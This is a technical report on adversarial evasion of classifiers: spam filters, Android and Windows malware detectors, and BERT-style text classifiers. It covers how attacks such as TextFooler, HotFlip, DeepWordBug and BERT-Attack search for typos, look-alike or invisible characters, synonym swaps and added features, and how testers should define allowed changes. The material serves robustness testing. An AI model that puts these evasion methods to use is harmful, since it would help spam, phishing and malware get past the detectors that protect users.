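# Adversarial text and binary inputs against supervised classifiers, and how far adversarial training helps

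## What adversarial inputs are, and why text and binary data need their own methods

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Spam filters sort messages, malware detectors sort files, and intrusion detectors sort network traffic. Most learn their sorting rule from examples, and some of their inputs come from people who want them to fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier mislabel it, while its true label stays the same. If altering three words in a spam message gets it past the filter, the message is an adversarial example because it is still spam to the person who receives it.

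Researchers developed much of the theory of adversarial inputs, and the best-known methods for producing them, using images. Letters, yes/no features and bytes behave differently from pixels, which affects how testers search for adversarial examples and how strongly a failed search suggests that a classifier is robust.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives inputs paired with their correct labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Spam filters of the early 2000s are a simple example, because their parameters are little more than a list of word weights. Words common in spam get positive weights, and words common in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message to get its score, and blocks the message if the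 score exceeds a fixed number called the decision threshold. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on 490,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

Suppose a spam filter gives "free" a weight of +2 and "winner" a weight of +1.5, and its threshold is 2. A message with both words scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" (−1.2) and "agenda" (−0.8) lowers the score to 1.5, and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

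Raising a spam filter's threshold lets more legitimate mail through, but also more spam. False alarms are a particular problem for malware detectors, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. A false alarm rate of 2% on 100,000 harmless apps means 2,000 false alarms. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that developers therefore often set the threshold conservatively. But when Lowd and Meek cut their spam filters' false alarm rate from 10% to 5%, the filters became easier to evade, as one would expect when each blocked message sits closer to the threshold.

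Neural networks replace the sum of weights with a much longer calculation, but they too end in a score and a threshold. Training them requires a loss, a number that grows as the score moves to the wrong side for the true label. A common choice for two classes is

L = log(1 + e^(−y(s − θ)))

where s is the score, θ the threshold, and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The blocked message above has a loss of 0.20, and the altered version 0.97. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the calculation, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them so that the loss falls. An attacker can run the same computation with respect to the input, and move the input so that the loss rises.

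### Evasion, poisoning and the early history

Evasion means changing the input to a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or alters training data to corrupt the classifier. The Hotmail filters could have been poisoned through their labels, which came from volunteers, and Lowd and Meek acknowledged that some users might mislabel messages maliciously. This report covers only evasion. An evasion attack on an input x with true label y searches for an x′ in Δ(x) that the classifier labels as something other than y. The perturbation set Δ(x) contains every changed version of x that the tester allows, and the tester must fix it before the search starts.

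The first work on the problem concerned spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who is penalized for every change to a message. Spammers were already inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter and studied how much the spammer could learn about it from test messages alone. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes a person could hardly perceive made a deep network misclassify pictures. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013 and later reposted, independently used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files.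 The image results drew so much attention that many newcomers dated the field from 2014, a mistake that the review *Wild Patterns* (2017) set out to correct. Attacks on neural text classifiers and neural malware detectors followed, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) and *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016).

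### Messages, feature vectors and bytes

A text classifier first splits a message into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) illustrate a character change by turning "heart" into "herat" in the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart". A person still reads the word as "heart", but a word-level model has no embedding for "herat" and uses the one it keeps for unknown words, which may lie far from that of "heart".

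Grosse and colleagues represented each Android app as a row of ones and zeros. Each position stands for one property, such as making a certain system call or connecting to the internet, and holds 1 if the app has it. Most positions hold 0 because each app has only a few of the many possible properties.

Other detectors take a program file as it is, a string of bytes. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, but in program code it serves as a symbol, so bytes with close values need not have similar meanings. Changing a byte from 115 to 116, for example, can turn one instruction into another.

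### Why the image method fails here

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard recipe for images in one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the paper's best-known picture, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. These tiny changes matter because they all push the score the same way. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs and weights averaging 0.1, the shift is 105, even though nobody can see the changes. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

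In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits to a clean accuracy (accuracy on untampered images) of 98.63%. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attack using one gradient step cut accuracy to 60.20% at ε = 0.15 and to 1.72% at ε = 0.30. An attack using twenty smaller steps within the same limits cut it to 32.47% and 0.41%.

The formula has no useful setting of ε for an app whose features are all 0 or 1. With ε = 0.007, a feature at 0 becomes 0.007, but an app either makes a system call or doesn't. Rounding to the nearest legal value returns the feature to 0 and undoes the attack, as it does for any ε below one half. Above one half, rounding flips every feature whose gradient points towards the opposite value, and the result is no longer the same app. The attacker has to pick a few features and flip each one.

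For text, the gradient does exist with respect to word embeddings, which are ordinary numbers. Papernot and colleagues computed it for a classifier of film reviews, but "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite", so the gradient almost always points to a spot in the embedding space where there is no word. They instead chose the dictionary word that lay most nearly in the right direction, and repeated this word by word until the label flipped. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of 71 words. This is somewhat less impressive because the classifier had learned from these same reviews, and its clean accuracy on new ones was only 78.21%. One altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which few people would believe someone had written. Gao and colleagues pointed out the underlying problem, which is that words with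 nearby embeddings don't necessarily mean the same thing.

The gradient is also less reliable for discrete data. It gives the slope of the loss at one point, and that slope hardly changes when a pixel changes slightly. Replacing a word or switching a feature from 0 to 1 is a larger change, so the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the resulting loss. Attacks on discrete data therefore use gradients, when available, to rank candidate changes, and then check the candidates. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for classifiers of Bangla text, describes HotFlip, an early method for text, as working this way. Grosse and colleagues likewise added one permitted feature at a time and recomputed the gradient after each.

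That leaves a search through combinations, whose number grows quickly. If each word in a 20-word message has 10 possible substitutes, there are 11 choices per position, including the original word, and 11²⁰ versions of the message, about 6.7 × 10²⁰. A computer testing a billion versions every second would need some 21,000 years to try them all. Limiting the number of changed words makes the search much smaller. Only 200 versions differ from the original in one word, 19,000 in exactly two, and 1.14 million in exactly three. The totals are larger for binary data. An app with 300 properties that someone could add or leave out has 2³⁰⁰ versions, and ten freely chosen bytes give 256¹⁰, about 10²⁴.

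Such totals can mislead, though, when they count the same input more than once. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) consider a toy detector of automated Twitter accounts that uses two features, each of which the attacker may raise or lower step by step. They calculate 2⁶⁰ possibilities, which would take 36 years to try at a nanosecond each. But this figure counts sequences of steps, and a great many of them end at the same account. The attacker can reach fewer than 4,000 distinct accounts, so a search that skips those already tried would finish at once. Skipping repeats would not help with the 20-word message, because its versions are all different.

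Complexity theory supports the same reading. Dalvi and colleagues proved that finding the set of changes that gets a message past a simple filter with the least effort is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. They then gave a fast procedure that comes as close to the optimum as one likes. Lowd and Meek found a similar pattern for an attacker who can only send test messages to a linear filter. With yes/no features, it is NP-complete even to determine whether a given feature can ever affect the decision. Yet when all changes take equal effort, the attacker can efficiently find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. A spammer doesn't need the optimum, so a large search space protects a classifier much less than its size suggests.

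Hummel and colleagues followed their digit experiment with a text one. They trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to detect spam in text messages with 98.75% accuracy, then altered a handful of spam messages with digits in place of letters, stray spaces and a friendly closing phrase. The model still classified every altered message as spam, and they concluded that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. But their image attack had followed the gradient, while their text edits were fixed in advance and involved no search. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, did use a search, on a public collection of spam email. Random substitutions lowered their neural filter's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.6%. Substitutions selected by search, about a tenth of the words, lowered it to 39.8%, and an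 older word-weight filter fell from 97.1% to 15.1%. These results show that a text classifier can withstand arbitrary edits and still fail badly against chosen ones, though DistilBERT might not have fallen as far, since the models and messages were different.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that practical attacks on text search a finite list of candidate rewordings, so a failed attack proves less than a successful one. One working candidate proves that an adversarial example exists, but if none works, one may still exist outside the list.

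### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes the white-box setting, in which the model's parameters are available for computing a gradient. Real attackers rarely have this access, but defenders do because they own the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives testing against the worst case as the main reason to study this setting.

In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only the classifier's answers. With score-based access, the attacker sees the score that the classifier compares with its threshold, and can use the way it moves after each change as a rough substitute for the gradient. Testing every one-word change to the 20-word message takes 200 queries. Label-only access returns just "spam" or "not spam", and most single changes don't alter the label. Lowd and Meek got around this by starting with a blocked message and an accepted one, and turning one into the other a word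 at a time. The two messages on either side of the point where the label flips are right next to the threshold, where even a small change can alter the label. In their spam experiments, an attacker had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through without queries, but only 30 with them. A tester therefore has to state a query budget, the number of times the attacker may ask the target for an answer. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries.

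An attacker who can query the target can also attack it through a surrogate model. In the version that Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects messages or files like those the target handles, has the target label them and trains the surrogate on those labels. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, and so can compute gradients on it and send the resulting inputs to the target. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, which Szegedy and colleagues had noticed in images. For text, Kuleshov and colleagues found only moderate transfer. On a set of restaurant and business reviews, the models' accuracy was 88% to 95% on clean reviews. Adversarial examples cut it to between 33% and 50% for the four models they were made for, while the other models stayed between 78% and 91%. Biggio and colleagues also warn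 that following the gradient can lead into regions where the surrogate had no training data, and where its score is a poor guide to the target's.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation methods. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation method. A tester who measures only gradient-guided attacks would miss such edits.

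## Deciding which changes an attacker may make

A phishing test covers cropped logos or partly blurred pages only if the tester includes such edits in the perturbation set Δ(x). That choice can affect the result more than the attack itself. TextFooler, a 2019 attack, replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier mislabels the text. Against BERT, a widely used language model, it succeeded on 93.2% of a sample of Yelp reviews. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened the rules on acceptable replacements, and the attack success rate on the same classifier fell to 5.3%. On four other datasets it fell from 85–95% to 7–15%.

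Loose rules can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both, GeneticAttack did slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, describe the same problem in research on Android malware. They separate the capability set, the finite list of real modifications available to an attacker, from the strategy for choosing among them, and give every attack they compare the same capability set.

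### Characters

The usual limit for misspellings is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A tester can define Δ(x) as the set of strings within distance k of x. Counting only lower-case letters, "free" has 229 neighbours at distance 1. One of them is "fee", which reverses the meaning of an offer. Edit distance is also a poor guide to what a reader notices. Turning "heart" into "herat" counts as two edits, while replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter counts as one.

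Sets of allowed character changes therefore need rules about where the changes may fall. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) let their visible attacks alter only the 500 most frequent spam keywords, by at most one character each. The attacks may not change links, email addresses or phone numbers, which a spammer needs intact. But the paper's formula for the one-character rule limits the number of changed words to one per message. This permits far fewer changes than the text describes, so anyone comparing results with theirs needs to know which rule the code enforced.

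### Words

For attacks that replace words, the tester lists the permitted replacements for each word, limits the share of words that may change, and sets filters that the finished text must pass. Morris and colleagues sort the filters into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" fails the meaning filter, and changing "compare" to "compares" fails the grammar filter. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails the third kind because it makes a reader suspect tampering. The fourth kind limits edit distance, which excludes heavy misspelling.

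Many of the replacements that synonym attacks consider are not synonyms of the original word in its context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from the dictionary database WordNet. Only about 20% matched the word's sense in the sentence, while 75.4% belonged to another of its senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet lists "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which belongs to a different sense. Other attacks take words with nearby embeddings, or have a language model propose words for that position. Of every 30 candidates from these methods, on average at most 0.22 were synonyms of the right sense. A word that WordNet doesn't list may still suit the context, but Chiang and Lee found that most of the remaining candidates were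 unrelated words.

The filters miss many of these bad swaps. A sentence-similarity filter turns both versions into embeddings and requires their cosine similarity to exceed a threshold, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. Chiang and Lee found that swapping in antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as swapping in synonyms. Even with up to ten words replaced by random common ones, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. They also tested LanguageTool, a grammar checker that some attacks use. They took 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors and made an average of 4.37 verbs in each ungrammatical, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per sentence.

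### What readers make of the results

Two studies asked people about word-level attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, paid crowd workers to rate 100 swaps in context from each of four attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 adults more than 3,000 film and service reviews, some original and others altered by nine attacks. The table shows the four attacks that both studies covered.

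| Attack | Source of replacements | Similarity rules | Success on Yelp reviews (Hauser and colleagues) | Swaps rated as keeping the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that readers still labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest word embeddings | word ≥ 0.5, sentence ≥ 0.878 | 90.5% | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 92.2% | 13% | 74.8% |
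| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from BERT | sentence ≥ 0.2, at most 40% of words | 93.5% | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 50 proposals from BERT | sentence ≥ 0.936 | 31.5% | 3% | 55.4% |

BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity rule, but readers in both studies gave it the worst ratings. A score of 55.4% is close to guessing when reviews are either positive or negative.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of these attacks' successful examples don't preserve meaning. Their calculation treats an adversarial example as valid only if every swap in it is. If 24% of swaps pass, a text with two swaps passes 5.8% of the time, and one with three passes 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of swaps that TextFooler makes gives about 4%. Yet readers gave the right label to 85.9% of TextFooler's examples. Both figures can be right because a film review can lose some of its meaning and remain a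 bad review. The 85.9% figure is the relevant one for testing a classifier, since an adversarial example has to keep its true label. A swap can also preserve the meaning but change the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when a classifier separates modern from early modern English.

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original's, across all nine attacks. They also mislabelled 11.22% of the original texts, so some of that disagreement is ordinary reader error. They suspected that a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they identified 45.28% of the changed words. When told how many words had changed, they identified 52.38%.

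The suspicion figures probably overstate what would happen in an inbox, because the questionnaire began by explaining computer-altered text, which put readers on the alert. The study also covered only English reviews of at most 50 words. Changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on whether readers labeled them correctly, so a perturbation set that only caps the number of changed words does not protect the true label.

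Language models now do some of this rating. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people checked an automated judge on 150 examples, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.680 and 0.639 between the judge and each person, and 0.634 between the two people. A judge may still approve a pair because almost nothing changed, so *perturber* (2026) reports edit distance alongside the judge's verdicts.

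### Yes/no features

Grosse and colleagues allowed their attack to add only features from the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and the permissions it wants. Each addition takes one extra line and doesn't interfere with what the app does. For a feature vector x of zeros and ones, a set of this kind is

Δ(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for all i, x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i outside I, and Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ k }

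where I is the list of features that may change and k the largest number of additions. The first condition permits 0 to become 1 and forbids the reverse. With 300 features available to add and k = 3, the attacker has about 4.5 million versions to choose from, instead of 2³⁰⁰.

Most Android studies keep the first condition, allowing only additions, because a 1 stands for something the app already has. Removing it may break the behaviour that makes the app malicious, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) points out, while adding something the app never uses leaves its behaviour unchanged. But some features can be hidden from a detector without removing the function behind them. *StratDef* (2022) gives disguised system calls as an example. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*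 (2023) lets attacks remove restricted system calls, network addresses and component names, but not requested permissions or hardware. Allowing only additions is therefore a cautious convention that real attackers need not follow.

### Feature space and problem space

So far the attacker has been editing a vector, or list of numbers, but a real attacker has to deliver an app, a file or a network connection. Researchers call the set of these objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z). Nobody can reliably run φ backwards, because many programs may share one vector and some vectors belong to no program. This is called the inverse-mapping problem.

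Even in a plain table of records, some feature vectors are impossible. Dyrmishi (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, gives the example of a credit-scoring system, where a customer's average number of transactions per month can't exceed the total. An attack that adjusts each number separately may break this rule. *CaFA* (2025) identifies violations of such data-integrity rules as a frequent reason feature-space attacks can't be carried out.

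Programs have a further difficulty, which Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call side-effect features. Suppose that the best feature-space change is δ, which adds one system call. To put that call into a working app, the attacker also has to add whatever the call depends on, and this switches on other features, η. The detector receives

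φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where T is the modification of the real app. The attacker usually can't compute η in advance, and it may push the score either way.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. If an exhaustive search of the feature space finds no attack, the classifier is safe from real modifications. This holds only when the feature-space set includes every vector that a real modification can produce. A set limited to manifest features leaves out the side effects of added code, so passing a test on it does not rule out attacks that add code. A successful feature-space attack also doesn't prove that a working evasive program exists, and *Phantomware* (2026) notes that for some malware samples and detectors there may be none.

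Problem-space attacks start from modifications that can be made to a real program, so they don't need to invert φ. McFadden and colleagues build their capability set from self-contained fragments of harmless apps, and they know in advance how each fragment changes the feature vector. The perturbation set is then everything that combinations of these modifications can produce.

### Bytes

For raw files, the tester lists which parts may change, which must not, and how much may be added. The size of a change is a poor measure of its effect, because a large addition that the program never uses leaves its behaviour intact, while one altered byte can stop it running. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) therefore defines the allowed changes to Windows programs by a list S(x) of permitted actions and requires that the program's behaviour stay the same.

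Kulynych and colleagues assign a cost, which can be an amount of money, to each change an attacker may make. They represent the possible versions of an input as points in a graph and the permitted changes as arrows between them. Δ(x) then contains every version the attacker can reach within a given total cost.

### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing a problem-space attack has to specify. A tester defining Δ(x) has to specify them too.

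Available transformations, or the capability set, are the modifications an attacker can make. Preserved semantics means the modified object still does what it did before. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a suite of tests that both versions must pass. In *HashTran-DNN* (2018), for example, researchers ran 496 altered apps in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they were still malware.

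Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, and usually only a person can judge this. The last condition is robustness to preprocessing. If the defender applies a cleaning step A before classification, the altered object T(z) must come through unchanged, so A(T(z)) = T(z). According to Pierazzi and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues' additions fail this condition because a program that looks for unused permissions could remove them. Altered text must meet the same condition, and Salman and colleagues dropped one kind of invisible change because it didn't survive delivery to a real phone.

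### Who decides that the label still holds

Spam, phishing and hate speech take effect when somebody reads them, so a spam message is no longer spam if the reader doesn't see an offer in it, whatever its edit distance from the original. The label on malware depends on what it does when a machine runs it, and the victim normally never sees the code, so the tester has to run the malware to check its label.

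How natural the input must look depends on the situation. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents and don't care that someone has altered them. Likewise, someone who receives a message containing "fr3e" may understand the word and still follow the link. For code, appearance matters when an analyst will look at it.

### When the set is wrong

Allowing too wide a set of changes makes attacks look more successful than they are. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 90 of 100 spam messages, but readers find that 25 of those 90 are no longer spam. Then only 65 are adversarial examples. Similarly, a change that breaks a malware program may leave it harmless, and a detector that then labels it harmless is correct. Training on such inputs with their old labels teaches the classifier to make mistakes.

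A set that is too narrow is harder to spot, because it results in a reassuringly low attack success rate. Hauser and colleagues consider the thresholds of Morris and colleagues (0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences) too strict because they exclude many swaps that people accept. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) takes a middle course, allowing changes to 10% of the words but forbidding swaps that change a word's part of speech or make the text much less predictable to a language model. It then has people confirm that the labels still apply.

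A tester can check a perturbation set as follows:

- Write the rules precisely enough for someone else to code them, and run that code on every adversarial example.
- Collect inputs that got past the classifier in real use, and count how many of their changes the set allows. A low share means that it is too narrow.
- For text, show readers original and altered messages in random order, without saying which is which, and ask for the label. Report their error rate on both.
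- For programs, run the original and the altered version and compare what they do.
- Send altered inputs through the same cleaning and delivery steps as ordinary ones.
- For feature-space tests, state which real modification produces each permitted change, and what else it alters.
- Report results for several values of k, and keep the set fixed when comparing attacks or classifiers.
- Date the capability set and review it, since attackers acquire new modifications.

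## Generating adversarial text

Once the tester has fixed the perturbation set, an attack searches it. TextAttack, an open-source library that includes many published attacks, divides every attack into four parts. The goal defines success, which is usually any wrong label. The constraints determine which texts Δ(x) allows. The transformation generates candidate texts by making a kind of change, such as adding a typo or substituting a synonym. The search method decides which candidates to send to the classifier, and in what order.

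A toy spam filter gives "free" a weight of +2.0, "prize" +1.5, "meeting" −1.0 and every other word 0, then adds a constant (the bias) of −1.5. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability of spam, and the filter flags a message as spam if p is above 0.5. "Free prize" scores 2.0, so p = 0.88.

Suppose the transformation is a misspelling. Removing "free" would lower p to 0.50 and removing "prize" would lower it to 0.62, so the search misspells "free" first. The misspelled word has no weight in the classifier, so p falls to 0.50, exactly on the threshold. Misspelling "prize" as well lowers the score to −1.5 and p to 0.18. The message now gets through, and people can still read the offer.

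### Characters

DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, does the same to neural networks in two steps. It first scores every word by its influence on the output. One of its four scores measures how far the output falls when the "unknown" token replaces the word. Two others, suited to networks that read text in order, compare the output with and without the word, one using only the text before it and the other only the text after it. The fourth is a weighted sum of these two.

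The second step edits the top-ranked words by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. "Computer" becomes "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". The published algorithm uses its whole edit budget without checking whether the label has already flipped, so it may change more than necessary.

Gao and colleagues tested it on the Enron spam corpus, a collection of company email and spam with messages averaging 190 words. A word-level network classified 96.4% of the unmodified messages correctly. With 30 edits per message, choosing words by the best of the four scores cut accuracy to 25.8%, while choosing them at random cut it to 67.8%. Random typos lowered this network's accuracy by at most 7.7 percentage points on the seven other datasets, so the spam filter was unusually fragile even to random typos.

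The type of typo made little difference, because a word-level model handles them all the same way. Its dictionary has perhaps 50,000 entries, while seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, so a random edit almost always produces an unknown word. Dictionaries of 5,000 to 20,000 words gave nearly the same results.

Newer models such as BERT split rare words into pieces. A common word is usually one token, but its misspelling may be split into three or four pieces whose embeddings the model learned from other words. Models that read single characters have no dictionary, which should make them more tolerant of typos. On Enron, the character-level network kept 75.4% accuracy under the most damaging DeepWordBug scoring function. But choosing the characters to change by gradient, which requires white-box access, cut accuracy to 69.0%. A filter that withstands a black-box typo attack may therefore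 still be vulnerable to a white-box one.

Look-alike characters work because a reader sees shapes, while the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, receives numbers. In Unicode, the standard list of character codes, the Latin "e" is number 101 and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is number 1077. A dictionary lookup compares the numbers, so "free" with one Cyrillic letter fails to match the entry, just as "frqe" does. Invisible characters have a code but take up no space on the screen, so inserting one inside "free" gives the tokeniser five characters where the reader sees four. In the toy filter, either change would have the same effect as a typo.

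A cleaning step before tokenisation can delete invisible characters and map look-alikes to ordinary letters, which undoes both changes. A tester can check whether this happens by printing the tokens of the altered message next to those of the original.

### Estimating a swap without trying it

A 160-character message written in an alphabet of 96 symbols has 15,200 possible single-character substitutions, and testing each one requires a run of the classifier. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of all of them from one run and one gradient computation.

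They represent each character as a list with one place for every symbol in the alphabet. The list holds a 1 for the character that is there and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one place to another. The gradient gives the slope of the loss L at every place, so the estimated change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the old and the new character. The attack computes this for every position and symbol, and picks the largest. For a model that uses embeddings, the same estimate becomes

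ΔL ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑL

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and ∇ₑL is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position.

This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the loss keeps the slope it has at the starting point. In the toy filter, the loss of "free prize" is log(1 + e^(−2.0)) = 0.127, and its slope with respect to the score is −0.119. Misspelling "free" lowers the score by 2.0, so the estimated increase in loss is 0.24, while the true increase is 0.57. For "prize", the estimate is 0.18 and the true increase is 0.35. The estimate ranks the two words correctly but gives only about half of each increase.

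Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news into four topics. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters, and it succeeded on 98.16% of test stories. In a smaller run, it needed to change 4.18% of the characters on average. Misspelling "local" as "loral" moved the word's representation inside the network close to those of "moral" and "coral", and misspelling "talk" as "taln" moved it close to those of "tall" and "tale".

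The same method was much less effective against a word-level classifier of film reviews when replacement words had to be close synonyms with the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, it found only 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the correctly classified sentences.

### Words

A spell-checker can undo a typo, but not the replacement of one correctly spelled word by another. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for attackers who see only the classifier's scores, makes such replacements as follows:

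1. Delete each word in turn, and record how much the score of the correct label falls.
2. Skip function words such as "the" and "when", and start with the most influential of the others.
3. Collect up to 50 replacements with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the word, using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together.
4. Discard replacements with a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence too dissimilar.
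5. If any remaining candidate flips the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

Two details affect how far the meaning can drift. In the comparison described earlier, Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 rather than 0.7. The paper's text describes comparing each new sentence with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the already altered version. Under the pseudocode's rule, small changes can add up to a large one without any step failing the filter.

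*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the synonym list with a language model. It ranks words by masking them, then gives BERT the whole sentence and takes the words BERT predicts as most likely at each position. The original word stays visible in this step because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One run of BERT supplies the candidates for every position. For a word that BERT splits into pieces, the attack combines the candidates for each piece. This takes a lot of computation, since a three-piece word with 48 candidates per piece has 110,592 combinations.

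Li and colleagues compared it with TextFooler and an older genetic algorithm on fine-tuned BERT classifiers:

| Texts (average length, clean accuracy) | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (43 words, 94.2%) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| Yelp reviews (157 words, 95.6%) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
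| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| Fake news (885 words, 97.8%) | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |

BERT-Attack changes roughly six to ten words whether a text is long or short, so it changes a much smaller share of a long text. A limit of 10% of the words therefore allows far more changes than an attack on a long article needs, but may block most attacks on a text message. BERT-Attack also changes fewer words than TextFooler, but it doesn't necessarily preserve more of the meaning, since readers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted fewer of its swaps than of TextFooler's.

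### Greedy, beam and evolutionary search

DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack are greedy, meaning that they choose changes one word at a time and never revise them. According to Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, a simple greedy attack runs the classifier d + k·w times, where d is the length of the text, k the number of words to change and w the number of candidate replacements. Changing five words in a 326-word film review, with 500 candidates, takes 2,826 runs. To reduce this number, they train one network to pick the words to change and another to pick replacements. After training, this method can attack new texts without querying the target, but it succeeds less often.

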